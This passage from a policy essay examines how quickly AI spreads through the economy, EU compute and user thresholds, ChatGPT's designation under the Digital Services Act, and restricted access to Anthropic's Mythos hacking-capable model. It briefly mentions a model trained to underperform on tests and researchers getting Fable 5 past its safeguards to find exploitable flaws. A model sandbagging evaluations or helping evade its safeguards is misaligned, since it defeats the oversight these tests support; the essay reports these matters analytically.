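The last group of proposals aims to help adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and diffusion a false one, and give two American examples. The ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. The legal status of small drones was unclear until the Federal Aviation Administration issued clear rules in 2016, after which the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. For AI, they suggest compulsory negotiations, overseen by a regulator, between AI companies and the news publishers whose work chatbots use. Publishers are now wary of such deals, often with reason. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund things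 that become more valuable as automation spreads, including training, open government data and a reliable electricity grid. They recommend that governments strengthen the safety net for people who lose out from automation, and consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

They also warn of three ways a rule can accidentally block useful adoption. A law can label a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", although reading scanned forms and deciding claims carry very different risks. It can give a model's developer duties that only the firm using the model could carry out. Or it can distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others, so a firm gets no credit for inventing a form of oversight in between. Under the break-even rule, this third mistake keeps the cost of checking high even after someone has found a cheaper way to check.

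These proposals would speed up some uses of AI and slow down others, but Narayanan and Kapoor offer no formula for deciding which. They criticise New York City for a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and they also criticise governments for being too slow to offer chatbots that explain taxes and benefits. Both complaints are fair, but an official would learn little from them about when a chatbot has been tested enough.

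### Decades, or sooner

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They call this their median expectation and put no probability on it. They base much of their case on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. They also dispute the common view that people are adopting AI unusually fast. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% who had adopted personal computers within three years, but computers were expensive and a chatbot can be free. Narayanan's slides put AI's share of working hours at 0.5% to 3.5%. The guide adds that ChatGPT's early growth slowed, and that it apparently had only 200 million users a year after reaching 100 million.

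Those figures are stronger evidence against very fast adoption than for adoption that takes decades, because an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the start whether it takes ten years or fifty. The historical cases are also few, and none involves a technology that could write its own software.

Methods had progressed extremely fast by late 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation non-profit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of task that models can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. On newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, it is now up to 27 hours for public models. It doubles about every 3.6 months (roughly tenfold a year). METR (2026)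 reported that from 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months (a little over threefold a year).

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Tenfold increases in the horizon also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

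A larger uncertainty is how far the trend extends beyond checkable work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, which did not surprise Kapoor. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. The gap with OpenAI's data was also widening, which is a more serious finding for anyone expecting rapid change. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend would predict.

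None of this directly tests the prediction, because METR measures the first step in the chain. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast. They also suggested that herding among researchers and hardware shortages might slow that progress, which has not held up well. Testing their main claim requires evidence about use.

The evidence so far is mixed. Revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the share of American firms using AI has barely grown in 2026, and AI has hardly affected national productivity. The most likely explanation is that a minority of customers, many of them programmers, are spending far more. If so, adoption has been fast in software, where mistakes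 are easiest to catch. Nineteen months is too short to settle a prediction about decades, but a clear AI-driven jump in productivity well outside software by about 2030 would be strong evidence against it.

### Patel and Amodei

Another possible explanation for a slow response to AI is that the models aren't good enough yet. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that diffusion is "cope", something people say when a model can't do a job.

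Patel compared an AI with a new employee. The AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what they learn. Hiring a stranger risks a bad hire, but an employer who is happy with a model can run more copies of it. AI should therefore be easier to take on than a person. Yet companies hire people all the time, and pay upwards of $50 trillion in wages, because people are useful. If companies hire people but don't adopt AI, Patel reasoned, the obstacle must be AI's limited abilities.

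Amodei agreed that some people use diffusion as a buzzword to dismiss AI, but insisted that the delay in adoption is real. He described two fast exponentials, one in the models' capability and another, downstream of it, in their spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, though "not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which a developer can set up very easily. Individual developers and young start-ups adopt such a product many months before "a large enterprise that does food sales". At the large company, it has to pass legal, security and compliance checks. Leaders who don't follow AI closely have to be persuaded that spending $50 million makes sense. They then have to explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan a rollout to 3,000 developers. The company also has to change permissions and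 have old software rewritten.

Amodei's spending plans depend on this view. His hunch, at about 50/50 odds, was that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five. Data centres have to be ordered a year or two ahead, and a company that bought enough capacity for $1 trillion of revenue would go bankrupt if it misjudged the year that revenue would arrive. So he was buying less than his technical forecast alone would justify. His purchases are better evidence of what he believes than his statements in the interview, although the head of an AI company also has a reason to blame slow sales on customers' paperwork.

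Patel and Amodei each had evidence that the other's explanation doesn't cover. Patel has long tried to get AI to pick the best clips from his transcripts. He rates the results at perhaps seven out of ten, and still hires people because he can't coach a model over months as he would an editor. He has no procurement department to stop him from using AI, so the obstacle is the model. Amodei himself said that models were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer, and that this was holding back deployment. But if a food company takes months longer than a start-up to adopt a tool that both can buy on the same day, the tool's limits can't be the whole reason.

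METR's measurements fit both accounts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a person with little or no context, such as a new hire or freelancer. Patel's concern was with the employee who has been in the job for six months and knows what the boss likes. An AI could have a time horizon of several days and still do worse than that employee on a twenty-minute job.

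One could test the two explanations by comparing new firms with old ones that do the same work and have access to the same model. If organisational delay is the main obstacle, new firms will give the work to AI and hire few people for it, while old firms keep hiring and catch up gradually, even if the model doesn't improve. If capability is the obstacle, both will keep hiring until a better model comes out, then switch quickly. The comparison would be somewhat biased, because founders choose businesses that suit AI. One could also track AI use within large firms over time. Under Patel's explanation it should jump after major releases, and under Amodei's it should also climb steadily between them.

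The answer determines how much warning a regulator gets. If Amodei is right, widespread use will follow a capability by a few years. If Patel is right, today's slow adoption doesn't predict what will happen once models can do the work. Adoption figures would then stay flat until shortly before a government needed to act, so a test of capability would give the best warning.

### Whether AI can clear its own path

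A more capable model might also handle its own adoption. It could connect itself to a firm's files, teach the staff, fill in the compliance forms and check another model's output, which would lower almost every cost in the break-even rule. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole debate depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs, and sees no reason why it wouldn't. If it does, the speed at which people can change organisations may no longer matter.

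*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though better technology exists. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that were no longer bottlenecks, because earlier software had already dealt with them. In law, competition can absorb the gains, as each side uses the time it saves to create more work for the other.

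This reply is convincing about the need for permission but less so about the effort involved. No model can grant itself a licence, make a court accept its signature, or shorten a drug trial that must follow patients for two years. But much of what Amodei listed is ordinary office work, which AI may soon do. Firms that refuse to reorganise can also lose customers to new firms that never had to. This competition would be slower in medicine, where a newcomer needs a licence, than in advertising.

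The guide says that many of these limits are external "and should be", so the reply is partly a recommendation. Governments can lift limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to lift some. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and their effects on society. They ask how to speed up drug testing and criticise resistance to self-driving cars. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they do not think preserving the status quo should be a goal in itself. Their position is reasonable, but it makes the forecast of decades less secure, because the more their reforms succeed, the less time the bottlenecks will provide.

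The external limits are weakest inside AI companies. A developer that uses its own model to build the next one is both maker and adopter, so it has no customer to persuade. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

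Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs, while maintaining that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, though the team plans to repeat the test as models improve. A rule that applies only after public adoption would miss developers' internal use of AI for research altogether. Covering that use requires a capability threshold, or at least a duty on developers to report what they do with their own models.

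### Who pays for a rule

Another drawback of rules on use is that they put costs on every adopter, while rules on developers do not. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published this objection in 2025. At twelve reports a month, the surveyor's five-minute reviews take an hour, which costs her $60, or $720 a year. If ten developers each had to spend $10 million a year on testing, the total would be $100 million, as much as the reviews would cost about 139,000 surveyors. If the developers passed it all on to ten million subscribers, each would pay $10 a year. This is a strong reason for a government that wants AI to spread to regulate a few large companies instead of the surveyors.

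But some rules on developers also burden adopters. If a rule delays a model by six months or makes it refuse too many requests, everyone who would have gained from it loses something, and compliance budgets don't include that loss. Developers also often lack the information they would need to prevent misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which may be marketing or an attempt to steal a password. The model that writes it doesn't have the information to distinguish the two, so a developer who has to prevent the theft must either block a lot of honest marketing or let some thefts through. An email filter or a browser warning has a better chance of catching the attempt.

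Rules on use can also cost less than the objection implies. Many already exist and apply with or without AI. A doctor who relies on a chatbot is still liable for malpractice, so a regulator may only need to explain how the existing duty applies. That can save adopters money, as the drone rules did. Regulators can limit new duties to risky tasks, which would leave most of a firm's AI use unaffected. There is also some justice in charging the people whose use creates the danger. If the surveyor's carelessness can cost a buyer $20,000, she should have a reason to be careful.

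It is better to ask who can prevent a given harm with the least effort. If a chatbot invents measurements, the supplier can reduce the fault once for all its customers, while each surveyor would have to catch it in every report. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since they hold both developers and deployers responsible for preventing accidents. However, the supplier cannot know whether the surveyor went into the loft.

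## Two thresholds in European law: training compute and number of users

OpenAI comes under two European Union laws that add duties above a threshold, one based on the compute used to train a model and the other on a service's number of users. The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations of training compute. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice that by outside estimates. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which mostly concerns social networks, marketplaces and search engines, sets its threshold at 45 million users a month, about a tenth of the EU's population. ChatGPT's search function passed that number in 2025.

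### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators would like to know what a model can do before anyone builds it, and training compute is the closest proxy they have. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, explains that models make fewer errors as training compute grows, following fairly regular curves called scaling laws. Practical abilities also improve, but less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped well above chance. If such jumps are possible, regulators have a reason to inspect every model above a certain compute threshold, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

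Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an inspector could check the estimate against billing records. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because training a model that reaches it costs tens of millions of dollars.

The AI Act counts all the compute that goes into improving a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If the total exceeds 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must then test the model by state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also designate a model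 below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact, and can change the threshold.

American policymakers have preferred a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set reporting duties at that level, with a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, combined 10^26 operations with its $100 million cost test. SB 53, which California enacted, also uses 10^26.

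### Capable models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, a figure that includes training after the initial stage. These include some models that advanced the frontier, and many used "considerably less", according to the statement as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

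A law that relies on 10^26 alone therefore does not cover most of this year's Claude models. How much this matters depends on whether the law regulates companies or individual models. If it puts duties on any company that has trained a model above the threshold, one such model is enough for it to cover Anthropic. If it requires something for each model, such as a report before release, the smaller models are exempt, even those that were among the best in the world when they came out. A rival that trained only efficient models below the threshold would escape both kinds of duty.

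Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them would have overestimated how many of these models were covered. Compute may be verifiable in principle, but developers keep it secret for competitive reasons.

The European threshold works better, since a model trained with less than 10^26 operations can still exceed 10^25. Anthropic now recommends 10^25 too. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has urged the lower figure since June. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because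 the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That expectation makes the advice more credible, although a company of Anthropic's size can also handle new duties more easily than a start-up that the lower threshold would cover.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would help only for a while. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If so, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability halves every nine months and falls tenfold in about 30 months (9 × log₂10). If efficiency instead triples every year, as in the estimate that Carollo and colleagues cite, the tenfold fall takes about 25 months. At these rates, an ability that requires 10^26 operations today would require 10^25 by early or mid-2029.

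Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because they let more developers cross any fixed threshold. Only two models had exceeded 10^23 operations in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the article appeared. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of unremarkable models and misses a growing number of capable ones.

One remedy is to adjust compute for algorithmic progress, much as economists adjust wages for inflation, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate this "effective compute". Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed using pretraining loss for limits that AI companies set for themselves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is a more direct measure of ability than compute, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve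 science problems and write code.

A compute threshold also misses some dangerous models. When researchers set MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. Improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, while using very little compute themselves. Developers can also get better answers from the same model by letting it work longer on each question.

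For such reasons, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends using any compute threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Capability tests measure more directly what regulators care about, but they cost more, come later and lack common standards. A tester can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. A developer could even train a model to do badly on a known test.

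### ChatGPT passes 45 million users

The DSA requires online services to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU over six months. The Commission can designate those that reach 45 million as "very large online platforms" or "very large online search engines", which have extra duties. OpenAI publishes this figure for ChatGPT search, the features that look things up on the web.

The earliest figure below comes from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page that OpenAI updates.

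| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported that OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on 22 October 2025. GDN Online reported that a Commission spokesman told journalists that large language models might come under the DSA, but that this needed a "case-by-case" analysis. The Commission was still considering the matter six months later, when *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the figure of about 159 million. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a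 very large online search engine on 31 August 2026.

Reports differ on when the extra duties begin. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives the end of December 2026, four months after the announcement. But the four months run from the notification of the designation, and the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027.

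The duties will therefore begin between 15 and 21 months after ChatGPT search crossed the threshold. Its six-month average was below 45 million at the end of March 2025 and far above it at the end of September. If growth was smooth, it crossed in April 2025, about 20 months before the duties begin. OpenAI published a figure above the threshold about six months later, the Commission made its decision ten months after that, and OpenAI has the last four months to prepare. By September 2026, use had grown to more than four times the threshold, equal to about 41% of the EU's population.

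The ten-month delay came from the legal question of whether a chatbot is a search engine, not from a dispute over the number of users, which was nearly three times the legal threshold. The Commission could have started on that question in spring 2025, when OpenAI reported 41.3 million users and was clearly about to cross the threshold. If it had settled the question by October, the duties could have begun in February 2026. Any user threshold for fast-growing products needs this kind of early work, because a service that nearly triples in six months can outgrow the assumptions behind a rule before officials are ready to apply it.

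### Searches and conversations

The DSA was written before ChatGPT existed and has no category for chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that this definition covers a written answer as well as a list of links. OpenAI therefore counted people who used ChatGPT to search, but not those who only asked it to draft a letter or talk through a divorce, because such conversations need not involve the web.

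The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and commentators disagree about how much of it the duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers information retrieval but not the chat function. She adds that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function may qualify as one. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) had proposed treating ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. The disagreement will probably last until the Commission reviews OpenAI's first risk assessment.

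The user count leaves out long private conversations, which are the focus of much of the worry about chatbots and mental health. This matters because the Commission's list of risks to assess includes harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. The count for ChatGPT's search function includes someone who looks up a single train time, but may not include a teenager who spends three hours a night confiding in ChatGPT.

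The law firm Slaughter and May explains that OpenAI must assess systemic risks every year and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must reduce the risks it finds, pay for independent audits and set up an internal compliance function. Because it has started to sell advertising in ChatGPT in Europe, it must also publish a repository of the advertisements. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

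OpenAI must also give vetted researchers access to data, which may prove the most useful of these duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using the same right of access to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. The answer depends on what millions of readers do after they see a summary, which outsiders can't learn by testing Google's model.

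### The AI Act's own count of users

The AI Act also takes a model's reach into account. Annex XIII lists what the Commission may consider when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* summarises the list: the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost, time and energy of training, the results of capability tests, and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it. The Commission can also consider the number of registered end users.

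This presumption is much weaker than the one at 10^25 operations. It concerns only market impact, one item on the list, so reaching 10,000 businesses does not by itself give a developer new duties. The Commission still has to decide that the model poses systemic risk. That is sensible, because 10,000 businesses with five staff each would amount to only 50,000 people, one nine-hundredth of the DSA's threshold.

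Kaplan's disclosure made Annex XIII more useful. The Commission could still designate a leading model trained with less than 10^25 operations, based on its test results and number of customers. Regulators could not do this under a law with only a compute threshold.

But the number of registered business users is a poor measure of how many people a model affects. A company that builds the model into its accounting software may register once and serve 200,000 bookkeepers. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can run it on their own machines without registering. The California report notes that developers of such open models may not know how widely people use them, and that regulators may need other ways to monitor the market.

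### Effects that arise only from wide use

The objection that model tests miss harms from wide use combines two problems, and better testing can solve only one.

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote once in every thousand answers. If each of ChatGPT search's 185.6 million European users asked once, about 186,000 of them would get the wrong date. A tester who asked the question 500 times would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one error, and a tester who asked it 3,000 times would have a 95% chance. The harm becomes large only with wide use, but a developer who knew what to look for could have found the fault before release.

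Chatbots affect newspapers differently, because someone who reads a chatbot's summary of an article may not visit the newspaper's site. Verfassungsblog cites research that click-through rates from chatbots are 95.7% lower than from traditional search. The research comes by way of a publishers' trade group, which has an interest in the result, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figure. One lost visit is trivial, but many millions could put a local paper out of business, even if every summary is accurate. Testing the chatbot with questions wouldn't reveal this harm, because it depends on how many readers switch and how publishers respond.

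The DSA is better suited to this second problem. It requires large services to assess their effects on media pluralism and elections, and it lets researchers check. Under the AI Act, developers of the largest models must report serious incidents that happen after release, but a newspaper's gradual loss of readers is not such an incident.

Even so, the number of users is only a rough guide to such effects. If 2,000 employers use the same AI tool to screen ten million job applications, the tool has only 2,000 users, but a bias in it could shut the same people out of jobs at all of them. The California report recommends considering the type of use as well as the amount, with particular attention to hiring, housing, health and criminal justice. For harm that can occur with only a few users, some people propose mandatory testing before release instead.

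### Measurement and avoidance

Both thresholds depend on figures that companies calculate themselves. The California report warns, based on New York's experience with an earlier AI law, that many companies may decide a law doesn't apply to them if the decision is theirs alone. User numbers are somewhat easier for outsiders to check than compute, because surveys and web traffic can be used to estimate a service's size. But the DSA figure still depends on which features the company includes and whom it counts as an active user.

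A developer could avoid a compute threshold by moving part of the training to another company or by choosing a counting method that gives a lower total. It could also train more efficiently, which is legal and saves money. The user threshold is harder to avoid, because a service would have to turn users away to stay below it. Its weak point is the definition of the service, as the ten months spent on ChatGPT showed.

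The compute threshold's advantage is that it can apply earlier. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so a law can impose duties that begin during training, such as cybersecurity or care over the choice of data. A user threshold cannot sensibly trigger a duty to choose training data carefully, because the data was chosen before the product became popular. The user threshold's advantage, as with any rule that waits for adoption, is that it applies once there is evidence of real effects.

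### Whether the rules slow adoption

ChatGPT search grew from 11.2 million to 185.6 million European users without the extra DSA duties, so we can't use that growth to predict the duties' effect. Growth had already slowed, from 192% in the six months to September 2025 to 32% in the next six months and 17% in the six months after that. If it slows further in 2027, critics may blame the DSA, but they would have to show that growth slowed more than this trend would predict.

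The cost of compliance is unlikely to discourage many users. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that complying costs a single large platform $150 million or, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, €260 million a year. Spread over 185.6 million users, the higher estimate is €1.40 each per year. A price rise of that size would barely change the break-even point for the surveyor who pays $20 a month for her chatbot.

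Delay is more likely to matter. OpenAI changes ChatGPT often, and it will now have to assess some new features before Europeans can use them. Slaughter and May note that there is little guidance on how to do this for generative AI. If OpenAI reads the duty cautiously, Europeans may wait months for features that Americans already have. The AI Act could similarly delay whole models, although a developer that knows it will exceed 10^25 operations can prepare much of the paperwork while the model trains.

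Both thresholds spare small companies, which compliance tends to hurt most. The EU's general data protection law, by contrast, applies to firms of every size. After it took effect, profits fell by 12.1% at small IT firms and by 4.6% at large ones, according to a study that Verfassungsblog cites.

The DSA may have more effect on a service that is approaching 45 million users. At €260 million a year, compliance would cost it €5.78 per user, four times what it would cost ChatGPT. A free chatbot that earned €3 a year from each European user would take in €135 million at the threshold and could lose money by crossing it. The true cost would probably be lower, since the estimate is for a large platform, but the company would still have a reason to delay advertising in Europe.

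## Claude Mythos Preview and harm that needs few users

In the spring of 2026, about 50 organisations had access to an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview, far below the EU's user thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million people. Yet Anthropic, which developed the model, considered it too dangerous to release to the public. It was better than all but the most skilled people at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. One hostile user could have done serious damage with it, so a regulator who waited for wide adoption would have acted too late.

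### Who received the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with a programme for sharing it with defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, nearly all of them without human guidance. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

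Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful, and most outsiders could not try Mythos. But there is some independent evidence of what it can do. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Releasing a model only to selected users is called managed access. Anthropic reasoned that attackers can use a software flaw only until somebody fixes it, so the people who maintain widely used software should get the model first. The launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that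 build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

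### What happened to access afterwards

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

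The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. A new classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

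Anthropic has since widened access in two ways. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a specific result, such as a patch or an alert. Customers can't prompt the model, so they can't ask it for an attack. Security teams can also apply for direct access, which has had three tiers since October.

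New versions have kept the split between a public model and a restricted one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version, Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted security teams and life scientists, while the public can use the same underlying model, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2. The public therefore waited only nine weeks, from April to June, for most of what a model of this class can do, but still doesn't have access to its hacking skills.

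### Why slow adoption does not protect anyone here

Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their forecast of slow change to crime. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention, they accept that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

The break-even rule explains why, because the surveyor has to check every report, while a criminal gang has no compliance costs and no customers to protect from the model's mistakes. If 99 attempts fail and the hundredth gets into a bank's systems, the gang has lost only a little computing time on the failures.

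Defenders have to be more careful than attackers. A hospital that installs a patch without testing it may break a system that its doctors need. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) mentions the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. Automated defence is also harder to trust than automated attack. In September an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

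Slow diffusion gives office workers time to retrain, but it leaves hospitals exposed for longer, because a few users are enough to cause the harm while protection depends on thousands of organisations adopting better defences. Regulators therefore have reason to restrict access to a capability like this one while speeding up its adoption by defenders.

Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism about misuse on a separate argument, that new tools can help defenders more than attackers. Their example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than intruders do and paid for much of the tools' development. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were rough, and that 15-year-olds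 could bring down leading shopping sites. They also accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk this time.

### Using the adaptation buffer

The participants in this debate disagree about how to use the adaptation buffer, Toner's term for the time before a capability becomes widely available. None of them proposes waiting until AI hacking is common.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay wide availability, for example by keeping their newest models private for some months. Researchers can also forecast a dangerous capability, so that preparations start before it arrives. She opposes any attempt to block access indefinitely, which she compares to controlling uranium in a world where bombs needed less and less of it. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil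 contains traces of uranium.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to sort the measures a government could take during the buffer. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. "Capability-modifying" measures affect the first two steps by changing what developers build or who can use it. Adaptation leaves those two steps as they are and affects the last three.

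Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can also train staff to spot such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files, which they call defence. Finally, it can plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief who gets in learns less, which they call remedy. All three would also help against a criminal who writes the emails himself, without AI.

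Project Glasswing combined the two approaches, since Anthropic restricted the model to give its partners time to adapt. The combination matters for adoption because restrictions also block honest uses. For example, a filter that might hinder a terrorist by stopping a chatbot from discussing viruses also hinders biology students. A society needs fewer such filters when its other defences are better.

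A buffer can still be too short. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also doesn't think adaptation would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years.

### Why restriction gets harder with time

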